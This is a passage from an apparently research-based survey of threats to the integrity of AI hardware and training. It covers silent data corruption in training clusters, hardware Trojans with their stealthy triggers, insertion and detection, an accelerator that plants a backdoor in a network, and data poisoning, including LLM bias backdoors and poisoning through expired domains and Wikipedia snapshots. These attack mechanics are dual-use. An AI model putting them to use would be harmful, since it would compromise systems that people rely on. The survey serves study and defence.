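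These results conflict with some conclusions of earlier fleet studies. Wang and colleagues had reported that failing tests used the defective instruction far more often than passing tests, and they used this difference to identify the faulty instruction. Vavelidou and colleagues examined 22 defective servers that only one program had detected, although other programs used the same failing instruction. In 13 cases, the detecting program was not the one that used the instruction most, so counting instructions is an unreliable way to identify the faulty one. Heavy use may still matter, since the detecting program was the heaviest user in the other nine cases, and Wang and colleagues saw more errors when they raised the load at nearly constant temperature.

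Studies also disagree about which part of the chip is defective. Wang and colleagues named five vulnerable features, including vector and floating-point arithmetic, and suggested that developers could concentrate on these. SEVI, a 2026 study that tested only vector instructions, attributed errors to the circuits that multiply vectors. ITHICA found errors in vector instructions on 46 servers, but on 31 of them other kinds of instruction failed too. A test limited to vector instructions would have suggested a defect in the vector unit in all 46 cases. Vavelidou and colleagues don't claim to know the defect's location, because a program cannot observe which circuits carried out an instruction.

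### How often a large cluster makes an error

Mitra and colleagues measured how often known defective chips gave wrong results. The median for machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models, was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking. A chip with this rate makes an error every

1,000,000,000 / 916,000 ≈ 1,092 hours,

or about every 45 days. Now suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and one in 1,000 is defective. The 100 defective chips together make an error about every 11 hours.

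This estimate assumes that nobody removes the defective chips, that they constantly run work like the training jobs Google checked, and that the checks catch every error. It also assumes that each defective chip errs at the median rate, but the total depends on the mean, which could be much higher if a few chips err constantly. In Alibaba's tests, rates ranged from one error in 100 minutes to hundreds per minute. If the mean is much higher, the cluster would make more errors than estimated, mostly on its worst chips, which would also be the easiest to find.

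Dixit and colleagues cite an IBM target of 114 silent errors from radiation per billion hours for one of its server systems. The median defective processor in Google's tests had 820,000 silent errors per billion hours. If one processor in 1,000 were defective at that rate and the rest were sound, the fleet would average 820 per processor, about seven times IBM's target.

Error counts reported from real training runs are roughly in line with the calculation above, which would give about 19 wrong outputs for a run of Llama 3's size and length. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The comparison is rough because the chips are of different makes and Meta's figure includes only errors that interrupted the run and were traced to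 their cause.

### What defective chips do to a model in training

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether one wrong number among the trillions in a training run does any harm. They trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They fixed the order of operations so that any difference had to come from the defect.

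The errors had little effect within a single training step. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient, the set of adjustments to the model's weights, was 5.1% of the gradient's correct size. During pretraining, the average prediction error on the defective machines was almost the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. On one machine, the weights showed no drift for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that training then widens the gap.

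A defective processor can change the course of training, but the resulting model is usually no worse. When researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, most of the models from defective machines were about as accurate as those from a healthy machine. Their answers changed no more than they did when the training examples were reordered. However, on one defective machine, the prediction error jumped near the end of training on one task, and the finished model got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

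The experiment exaggerates the problem because each model trained entirely on a defective machine, while a large run would have only a few such machines among thousands. It may also understate the problem, because the pretraining runs were short and the models fairly small. Measurement also affected the error rate on one machine, which made errors at every step of normal training but only rarely when the researchers paused it to compare intermediate results, probably because the pauses reduced the load on the chips.

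Other researchers insert errors artificially, which lets them choose where each error occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits while training two small language models. Most errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, caused a jump in prediction error that later training corrected. But errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely raised prediction error at the time and did the greatest lasting damage. The faults were momentary and corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of training steps, so the experiment is better evidence of which parts of a model are most vulnerable than of how much harm a real defective chip would do.

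### Repeated testing and redundant computation

Manufacturers rarely spend more than several minutes testing each chip, because longer tests cost too much on a production line. A data centre can run tests for hours and repeat them for years, so it may also catch early-life failures. Meta uses Fleetscanner to test machines that are out of service and Ripple to test machines while they run workloads. Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have built chips or systems that can apply factory-style tests in the field. These tests control and read the chip's internal signals directly, and the test patterns can be updated after the chip ships.

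Targeting the tests better also helps. In one of Alibaba's production environments, 560 of the 633 test programs never detected an error, so Wang and colleagues give more testing time to programs that have detected faults before. For defects that appear only at high temperatures, they propose limiting the processor's workload to keep it cool, which makes the triggering conditions less likely but doesn't remove the defect.

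Errors can go undetected in work done between tests. Redundant computation can catch them by doing the work twice and comparing the results, but this can double the amount of computation. Ma and colleagues suggest that in a large training run, a spare group of chips could repeat a different group's work at each step. They also tried attaching checksums to matrix multiplications, which takes less computation, but this was not reliable on their defective machines.

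Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recompute the latest training step only when an update to the weights looks suspicious. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues always recompute the queries and keys, where errors are hard to notice, and use lighter checks elsewhere. Their method slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

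Repeating a calculation on the same chip is most reliable for catching momentary faults. A permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice, as core 59 did whenever it calculated 1.1⁵³. ITHICA's results suggest that most defects that factory tests miss are less consistent, but running the second calculation on another chip avoids the risk of the same defect corrupting both answers.

An operator can also check only a sample of the work, because defects are permanent and one confirmed error is enough to remove a chip. When Vavelidou and colleagues compared results less often, the slowdown from their main set of checks fell from 2.2 times to about 1.6 times, and they still caught every server in the group of 14 that had made more than one error under full checking. But with sampling, a defective chip can deliver wrong results for some time before a check catches it.

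### Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors

A flaw in a whole product line is easier to recognise. Many owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors reported crashes, and in 2024 Intel said that a clock circuit in the processor core could deteriorate under high voltage and temperature. Faulty microcode and some motherboard settings had exposed chips to high voltages. As the circuit deteriorated, the processor needed a higher minimum voltage to work correctly, so a chip could run well when new and become unstable months later.

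The weak circuit was part of the design, but whether a particular chip failed depended on how it had run. Intel released microcode updates to prevent further damage, but they could not repair chips that had already deteriorated. It also extended the warranty by two years.

The processors in the data-centre studies often failed without crashing, and each had its own defect. One core returned 0 for 1.1⁵³, and nobody else had a core with that fault. Users therefore couldn't compare experiences as thousands of people with the same model of Intel processor could, and no single microcode update would correct every faulty chip in a fleet.

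### Defects that the fleet studies miss

All these rates are lower bounds, since an operator can count only the defects it finds. Vavelidou and colleagues set aside 20 servers that had each failed at least one test by Google or the processor's vendor. In six of them, neither ITHICA nor cpu-check found any error, so the detailed experiments used the other 14. Mitra and colleagues describe tests that seemed thorough because they were finding fewer and fewer defective chips, until further tests found many more.

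How the servers were chosen also affects the results. Many of the tests that first flagged Google's servers as suspect focus on arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that ITHICA's arithmetic checks found the most defects. Nobody has reported running ITHICA on a random sample of servers that seem healthy.

Researchers have mostly inferred the causes. Vavelidou and colleagues attribute the errors to manufacturing defects because they recur, differ from one chip to the next, and appear in chips of many designs and ages. This pattern makes radiation, design bugs and ageing less likely explanations, but it doesn't identify the physical fault in any particular chip or rule out a deliberate change to a single chip.

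Outsiders can do little to check the counts of defective processors. The manufacturer supplied Alibaba's main tests and has not made them public, and Google relies partly on its own tests. However, Alibaba got similar results with OpenDCDiag, an open-source set of tests, and Vavelidou and colleagues have released ITHICA. Other researchers can therefore run some of the same tests, but they don't have the defective chips, which the operators usually repair, return to the manufacturer or replace.

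## Experiments with chips altered on purpose

Data-centre operators can study accidental defects in their own machines, but researchers have had no similar supply of deliberately altered chips. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware Trojan and that all the examples came from academia. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who altered chips or chip designs themselves, then measured how much circuitry a Trojan needs and which tests miss it.

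### How a trigger stays inactive during tests

In a hardware Trojan, the trigger is usually a circuit that monitors signals already present in the chip. The simplest triggers combine several signals that are rarely active.

Suppose a signal has the value 1 in one of every 100 clock cycles. In a 10-second test at a billion cycles per second, this happens 100 million times. Suppose the trigger fires only when k such signals are 1 in the same cycle. If the signals are independent, the chance of this in any one cycle is (1/100)ᵏ, which falls quickly as k rises.

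| Signals combined | Chance per cycle | Expected activations in a 10-second test | Average time between accidental activations in use |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000001 | 116 days |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0000000001 | 3,170 years |

With six signals, the chip has a 99% chance of passing the test but would then misbehave every 17 minutes in use. To stay hidden, a trigger therefore has to be much rarer than the factory test requires. Even with ten signals, a million chips in constant use would produce an accidental activation about every 28 hours. The best trigger for an attacker is a combination that ordinary software almost never produces but a special program can produce at will.

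Some real signals tend to be active together and others never are, so the true chance may be far from one calculated as if signals were independent. Testers can also choose inputs that activate rare signals instead of running random ones.

A second kind of trigger is a counter that fires when it reaches a set value. A 56-bit counter that counts clock cycles takes about 2.3 years to fill at a billion cycles per second if the power stays on, and no factory test lasts that long. The attacker doesn't need to contact the chip, but can't choose when the trigger fires. Counting a rare event instead of clock cycles gives the attacker more control. However, a digital counter can take hundreds of logic gates, which an examiner might notice.

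An analogue trigger replaces the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and charge leaks out constantly. The capacitor stays almost empty when the wire switches only occasionally, but a program that makes it switch many times in quick succession pushes the voltage past a threshold, which starts the payload. For example, if each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full voltage and leakage is negligible, the voltage after n switches is 1 − 0.9ⁿ of its maximum, so it passes the halfway mark on the seventh. Designers normally simulate a chip as a set of zeros and ones, so the stored charge doesn't appear in the simulation.

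### A processor with a hidden login

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues altered Leon3, a published processor design with about 1.79 million logic gates. They ran the altered design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry can be reconfigured after manufacture, in a working Linux computer.

The first alteration increased the processor's gate count by 959, or 0.05%. When a chosen sequence of bytes passes through the processor, it lets ordinary programs read and change the operating system's memory. A program that sends the sequence can then take full control of the machine.

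The second alteration added 1,341 gates and gave the processor a hidden operating mode. To use it, the attacker sends the computer an unsolicited network message. When the operating system checks the message for errors, the contents pass through the processor, and the added circuitry stores them as a hidden program. The operating system then discards the message, but the program remains. It intercepts the password check and accepts "letmein" for any account. After the attacker logs in, the program removes itself.

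King and colleagues measured how much the attack slowed other software. The slowdown averaged 1.32% when an intruder who already had the administrator's password stole a file, and 1.34% when an intruder used the backdoor to steal the same file. Keeping the backdoor active all the time caused a 13% slowdown, because the hidden program occupied part of the processor's fast memory. A user might notice that, but using the backdoor briefly adds almost nothing to the slowdown from the theft itself.

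In this attack, the payload is mostly software that arrives after the chip is sold, so the attacker doesn't have to decide at the factory what the chip will do. King and colleagues made their changes in the design's source code, where the login backdoor took 117 extra lines. A dishonest designer or supplier of circuit blocks could also change that code, but a foundry employee would have to start from a finished layout.

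### Changing the silicon without adding circuitry

Manufacturers add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how each region conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that swapping the type of dopant in a few transistors can hold part of a circuit at a constant value. The change adds no gates or wires, and the layers that examiners usually photograph look unchanged.

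They applied the idea to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Software uses its output to make secret keys. The generator's last stage holds two random 128-bit values and uses one to encrypt the other. The Trojan fixes all the bits of the first value and 96 bits of the second, so only 32 bits remain random. The output still passes a standard set of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency, because encryption makes even a simple sequence look random. But as with the signature backdoors described earlier, the attacker knows something the tester doesn't, in this case the fixed bits, and so has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities to try.

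The generator also has a built-in self-test, which runs this stage on a fixed input and reduces 512 bits of output to a short checksum. Different outputs can have the same checksum, and the altered design still produced the expected checksum. For security reasons, Intel relied on this self-test alone, so testers had no other way to check that the stage worked.

This Trojan has no trigger, so the numbers are weak from the first day. The flaw stays hidden only because weak and strong numbers look alike. Becker and colleagues also altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its output stayed correct but its power consumption revealed the key.

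*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that examiners can see dopant changes by photographing the contact layer, where the wiring meets the silicon. This soon overturned the earlier claim that such changes are extremely hard to see. Photographing the contact layer takes up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. Examiners can therefore find dopant Trojans in principle, but only with extra imaging that would otherwise seem unnecessary.

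### Trojans in manufactured chips

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) had a processor based on the OR1200, a published design, manufactured with an analogue trigger inside. They used a 65-nanometre process. (The number was originally a length on the chip, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.) They connected the trigger to a wire that ordinary programs seldom switch. When the trigger fires, it sets the bit that records whether the current program has the operating system's privileges.

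The attack worked on all ten chips Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. When the wire switched 120 million times a second, the smaller of two trigger designs fired after an average of 7.4 switches. It reset about a millionth of a second after the switching stopped. At 10.9 million switches a second, it needed an average of 11.6 switches, and on two chips it didn't fire at all. They point out that an attacker could use this sensitivity, for instance by making a trigger that fires only in the cold.

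Five ordinary test programs, run at all six temperatures, never triggered the attack. Five is a small sample, but the programs came from different classes of application and exercised different parts of the processor.

The analogue trigger can be as small as one added gate. Yang and colleagues also built a purely digital version with a counter, which needed 91 cells (standard building blocks of a chip). The analogue trigger slowed the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 trillionths of a second, or 0.03% of a clock cycle.

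Yang and colleagues had laid out the processor themselves, so they knew the purpose of every wire. They argue that a foundry employee could learn this by extracting the netlist from the layout and simulating it, but they didn't have to do this themselves. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, tested a more realistic situation. They designed a chip with four encryption circuits, then took the role of a foundry insider who has only the finished layout.

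Researchers added a Trojan to each encryption circuit to leak the secret key through the chip's power consumption. When the circuit goes idle after an encryption, the Trojan draws one of four power levels, one for each possible value of two key bits. The attacker therefore needs 64 readings to recover a 128-bit key. The encrypted output is always correct, so no functional test can reveal the Trojan, but the attacker must be able to measure the chip's power consumption.

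The leak worked in every chip Perez and Pagliarini tested. They found an insider at a foundry could make the whole change in little over an hour, using the feature of ordinary design software intended for late corrections. This timing depends on the insider already being able to recognise the encryption circuit in the layout, which is plausible because such circuits have a regular structure. Finding the right wire in an unfamiliar processor could take much longer.

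### Looking for changes under an electron microscope

In all these experiments, the people who measured the Trojan knew where it was. Puschner and colleagues ran a blind trial in 2023. One of them, Thorben Moos, had already designed chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres and had them made. He couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered his design files. The others then compared the files with electron-microscope images of the chips, without knowing what he had changed or where.

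A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation or store one bit. The searchers polished the chips down to the lowest layers, took several thousand images, and wrote software that compared each cell with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that they found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three at 28 nanometres and none at 90, 65 or 40 nanometres. The software also flagged 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million, about one in 3,000.

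Altering the design files instead of the chips is a fair test of detection, because a mismatch between them looks the same whichever one was changed. But Moos's changes didn't have to be useful to an attacker, and he replaced cells without looking for the most similar substitutes. The detection rate might be lower against an attacker who looked for them.

The searchers suggested that a cleaner room, a microscope made for chip images and better algorithms might have caught the three changes they missed. At 28 nanometres, a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Whether sharper images would be enough depends on why the searchers missed those changes.

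### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reexamined the same images to separate the effects of poor image quality from real similarity between cells. The most useful features in these images, taken from the back of the chip, are bright dots, which are vertical electrical connections called vias. For each type of cell, the researchers aligned up to 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removes dust and other marks that appear in only one image.

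They then compared pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of dots that match. For example, if two cells have 16 dots between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

| Process | Average score | Pairs with identical patterns |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
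| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the closest pairs of cells perform opposite operations. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. Some inverters and buffers in the 28-nanometre library have the same pattern of dots, and an attacker who replaces one with the other reverses a signal without moving any wires.

Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this on Ibex, another published processor design. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, changed the circuit that checks a program's privileges so that the check always passed. They confirmed in simulation that the changes worked, but did not manufacture the chips. The Trojan has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as a program did something forbidden. A version that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more swaps, and each one would give examiners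 another chance to find it.

Better images would reduce noise, but they can't separate two cells whose dots are in the same places. Photographing the chip from the front would distinguish some pairs, but would show little or no difference between opposites such as the identical pair at 90 nanometres. Imaging that reveals dopants could separate some of the rest, at a high cost for a whole chip. The result covers this kind of image and four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, but they haven't tested any.

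Designers can avoid the problem by telling the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did this, the processor's area grew by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would stand out because the design would no longer contain a cell that looks like it.

Their method of comparing dots also found every change in the 2023 trial, including the three that the original searchers missed, although it raised more false alarms at 65 nanometres. They worked with images and results that were already public, so this was not a second blind test. Still, the result suggests that the original misses came from the matching method, since none of the three replacements was one of the truly identical pairs.

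### Why examiners can check only a sample

Stripping destroys a chip, so a buyer has to judge the rest of a delivery by the few that examiners strip. If the Trojan is in the masks, every chip made from them has it, and one sample may be enough. But a foundry could make a separate batch of altered chips and mix them with sound ones. If 1% of the chips are altered, examiners who strip five have a 95% chance of seeing only sound ones (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). They would need to strip 299 for a 95% chance of including an altered one.

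King and colleagues cite a price of up to $250,000 and a week's work to reverse-engineer one chip. At that price, reverse-engineering 299 chips would cost almost $75 million. The $250,000 figure is old, and it covers reconstructing a whole circuit, which is more work than comparing cells with a known design. X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, but the methods that show enough detail need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that few buyers can use.

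Measuring a chip's power consumption or timing leaves it intact, so a buyer could in principle check every chip. But most such methods need a reference chip known to be free of Trojans to show what the measurements should be. Comparing chips from one delivery with each other doesn't help if they all contain the same Trojan. A buyer can obtain reference measurements by measuring some chips, then stripping them to confirm that they match the design. The test is then only as reliable as that inspection, which may fail to distinguish cells that look alike.

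### Functional tests, power measurements and sensors

Functional testing requires only a description of what the chip should do, not a reference chip. But King and colleagues calculate that a processor with 16 registers, modest internal memory and 300 pins has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible states, so testers have to choose which ones to check.

Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, try to choose better test programs for buyers of off-the-shelf processors, who have neither the design nor a reference chip. They take a processor whose design is published and which has the same instruction set, run ordinary programs on it, and look for internal events that seldom occur. For a single signal, they measure rarity as the smaller of the shares of time it spends at 0 and at 1. A language model then writes programs intended to cause each rare event and revises those that fail.

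Researchers developed about 500 programs to cause 368 events on one open processor, then ran them on two others that stood in for bought products. The programs set off over 80% of the triggers based on the rarest 5% of events. The tests seem to transfer between designs, since one of the two other processors had a different internal organisation. But causing each event separately doesn't ensure that six of them ever occur together. The tester also has to notice the payload once it starts, which is difficult if the payload leaks information without changing any answer.

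Power measurements can detect large Trojans but not small ones. Yang and colleagues' processor used between 17 and 24 milliwatts when running ordinary programs. In their simulations, the trigger used half a microwatt or less, even when the attack program switched the wire as fast as it could. That is less than the variation of about three microwatts in their own measurements. Small manufacturing variations also make chips of the same design differ in power use, and a Trojan can be detected only if its effect is larger than those differences.

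A designer can instead put sensors on the chip. Earlier sensors measured how long signals take to travel, which A2 changes too little for them to detect. A sensor designed to detect A2 would monitor the wires an attacker is likely to use and raise an alarm when one switches unusually fast. Engineers have built such a monitor into a test chip along with an analogue Trojan. The monitor can stop an attack that every earlier test missed, but only if the designer guesses the right wires and kind of trigger.

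King and colleagues also consider running the same work on several chips and comparing the answers. A classic result in computer science is that a system needs 3m + 1 chips to tolerate m malicious ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. The chips would also have to come from different factories, or they might all contain the same Trojan. Only three companies in the world could make chips at 10 or 7 nanometres in 2019, according to *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019).

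### Detectors that learn from examples

Researchers have also used machine learning to train programs that recognise the parts of a netlist that belong to a Trojan. The programs treat the netlist as a graph, with gates as points and wires as links. They check the design before manufacture, so they might find a Trojan in a purchased circuit block but not one that a foundry adds later. Most were trained on a public collection of Trojans in circuits with at most tens of thousands of gates, while a modern chip has tens of millions or more.

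Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, tested three of these detectors on larger designs, with up to 9.7 million connections. They wrote software that finds rarely active places in a design and adds circuitry there that is structured like a Trojan but has a harmless payload. They trained the detectors on the public collection, then ran them on the new designs, which contained unfamiliar triggers.

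Popryho and colleagues summarise the result as a failure to detect the Trojans, but their detailed results are more mixed. One detector, HW2VEC, couldn't process the four largest designs. On the smallest design, it detected that something was rarely active but gave the wrong location, and on the next smallest it did no better than chance for the rarest signals. Another detector, NetVGE, still found parts of the affected regions in the large designs, with an accuracy of 49% to 70%, but couldn't locate the trigger. The team developed NetVGE in earlier work, so an independent comparison would be useful.

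Limited memory may explain the failure. To recognise a Trojan, a detector has to connect a trigger to a payload that may be many gates away. A large design doesn't fit in memory, so the software divides it into pieces or examines only a sample of the connections, which can cut the path between trigger and payload. Training on larger examples would help with unfamiliar designs but wouldn't solve the memory problem.

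### Making a design harder to alter

A designer can also try to fill the empty space in a chip's layout so that an attacker has no room to add a Trojan. Most layouts fill only 60% to 80% of the available area, because the wires need space. Filling every gap isn't practical, and A2 needs very little space.

Trippel and colleagues protect the wires instead. A Trojan like A2 has to connect to a security-critical wire, or at least run beside one, so they surround these wires with guard wires. If someone at the foundry moves or removes a guard wire, its electrical properties change, which a tester can detect by sending a pulse down the wire and measuring the reflection. In an analysis of a chip layout, the guard wires blocked even A2, with about 1% overhead in area and performance.

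Guard wires protect only the wires that the designer has identified as critical, and only against Trojans that add circuitry. Trippel and colleagues left out Trojans that substitute one component for another because they knew of no example that was both well hidden and controllable. Dorschel and colleagues' swapped cells are well hidden, and guard wires don't stop them because they need no new wires, but they still lack a trigger. To protect against both kinds of Trojan, a designer would need guard wires and a restricted set of cells.

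For the handover to the foundry, Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticating the layout file, limiting who can open it and logging every change. These measures cost little and would stop an outsider who intercepts the file, but a dishonest employee with legitimate access could still alter it.

### The foundry attacker's practical problems

None of these experiments shows whether an insider could get a change past colleagues and the foundry's checks. The researchers chose their targets, mostly open processors with published documentation, and took the time they needed. An attacker at a foundry would have to finish before the delivery date, which limits how much of the layout they could redesign.

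Becker and colleagues thought that the hardest parts of an attack in practice would be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the customer tests the chip. The experiments mostly assume that the attacker doesn't need to reverse-engineer the design. All the chips were made in 28-nanometre or older processes, so the results may not carry over to the far denser chips that run current AI models, which would be harder to attack and to examine.

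Detection rates have a similar limitation. Finding 37 of 40 changes doesn't mean the same method would find 92.5% of real Trojans, because nobody knows whether real Trojans resemble the ones in the trial.

### A clean model on an altered accelerator

A neural network can also malfunction because of the chip that runs it. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues showed this in *Evil from Within* (2023) with a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and a network that recognises traffic signs. They put the whole attack in the accelerator and left the network's file and all the software unchanged.

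Researchers first found that they could give a sign-reading neural network a backdoor by changing only 30 of its parameters. They then added a circuit that stores the 30 replacement values to the accelerator that runs the network. When the accelerator loads this network, the circuit replaces the original values with the stored ones. The network then reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads any sign that carries the attacker's visual trigger. The added circuit enlarged the accelerator by 0.24% and didn't slow it down.

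The fault therefore appears only when the accelerator is running the target network and the trigger is in the picture. Someone who tests the accelerator with other networks won't find it. Nor will someone who examines the network's file or runs the network on a different chip, because the altered parameters exist only inside the accelerator. A tester could compare the accelerator's answers with another chip's on the same pictures, but would probably see a difference only if one of the pictures contained the trigger.

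## Experiments with poisoned training data

The altered accelerator had an added circuit that replaced some of a network's parameters with the attacker's. An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data doesn't need access to the chip or the parameters, because ordinary training on those examples will produce the backdoor.

### How training produces a backdoor

Suppose a developer is training a model to recognise traffic signs from labelled photographs. An attacker copies some photographs of stop signs, pastes a yellow sticker onto each sign, changes the label to "speed limit" and adds the copies to the collection. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the average loss has two parts:

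L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_poisoned(θ)

θ stands for the weights, L_clean is the average loss on ordinary photographs, and L_poisoned is the average loss on photographs with the sticker, measured against the attacker's labels. The training program calculates only the total loss.

A model that ignores the sticker has a low loss on the clean images but a high loss on the poisoned ones. A model that calls every stop sign a speed limit sign has a high loss on the clean images. The total loss is lowest for a model that reads ordinary signs correctly but answers "speed limit" when a stop sign has the sticker, so training tends towards that model if the network can represent both rules.

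Poisoned examples can be a small share of the training data because no clean example contradicts them. If the attacker mislabelled one stop sign in ten without adding stickers, the nine correct labels would outweigh the wrong one. But if the attacker puts a sticker on each mislabelled sign, every stop sign with a sticker has the attacker's label, however many ordinary stop signs there are.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of mixture to train a language model, pairing requests that contain the trigger with the attacker's responses and ordinary requests with ordinary responses. The trigger can be a whole topic, such as a politician, instead of a particular word. The researchers found it easier to make a model negative about a topic than positive. Their attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the training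 data, whereas an outsider can usually add only a little poisoned data.

### Altered traffic signs

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained backdoored networks to read handwritten digits and traffic signs. For the digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another when the single pixel was present. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

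The traffic sign experiment used 8,612 photographs from the United States and three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks classified signs as stop, speed limit or warning signs.

| Sticker used as trigger | Accuracy on all ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
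| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only the overall accuracy would probably accept any of the three backdoored networks. Accuracy on speed-limit signs is more suspicious, since it fell by 12 percentage points in the network with the bomb trigger. But to notice this drop, the customer would need a model without a backdoor for comparison, as with the altered speech recogniser.

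Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work on a physical object as well as on an edited image.

Researchers found groups of units inside the traffic-sign networks that became active only when the sticker was present. Some of the sticker's effect survived when they kept the layers that detect visual features and retrained the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network read 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from a model that had learned from unpoisoned data.

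The attacker in these experiments trains the network for the customer, and so has more power than someone who can only add data. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the network would learn both rules. They also poisoned a large share of the training data, and reported that the digit attack worked even when "only 10%" of the training images contained the trigger.

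### Poison with correct labels

Someone who looked through the BadNets training data could notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. Khaddaj and colleagues' pictures of cats in hats are labelled correctly, so the same check would find no wrong labels. The hats appear more often with cats than with anything else, so the model learns to treat a hat as evidence of a cat. The effect may be weaker than with wrong labels, because a model can recognise most of the cats without using the hats.

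During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The text has no separate labels, so anyone who writes a document that ends up in the training data supplies both the input and the answer the model learns to give.

### Getting poison into a training set

In many early experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker could add examples to the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

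One way to poison training data affects large collections of images. Many of these are published as lists of web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures would be expensive or raise legal and privacy problems. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after someone made the list. By then some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys a domain can put a different picture at the listed address.

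At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests they received. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they returned an error message instead of a picture.

The attacker can't change the captions in the list, but can buy addresses whose captions already contain the desired label. Carlini and colleagues tested this in their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of trials, the trained model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label. Attacks meant to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded in over 90% of trials. Each attack targeted one picture, so the experiments didn't test a trigger that works on many inputs.

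The second route is through Wikipedia. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but many datasets use copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed, so if it took five hours to reach an article last time, it will probably take about as long next time. An attacker can make an edit shortly before then, and the copy will keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

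Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in this way. They based the estimate on past edits and didn't alter any articles. Limits on editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep the figure much lower. Smaller Wikipedias were often more vulnerable, because the program copies them faster and its timing is easier to predict.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also reports a search for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison data. The search found none in the two image datasets checked, though for LAION-400M it covered only a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed images.

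### What has changed since the web-scale study

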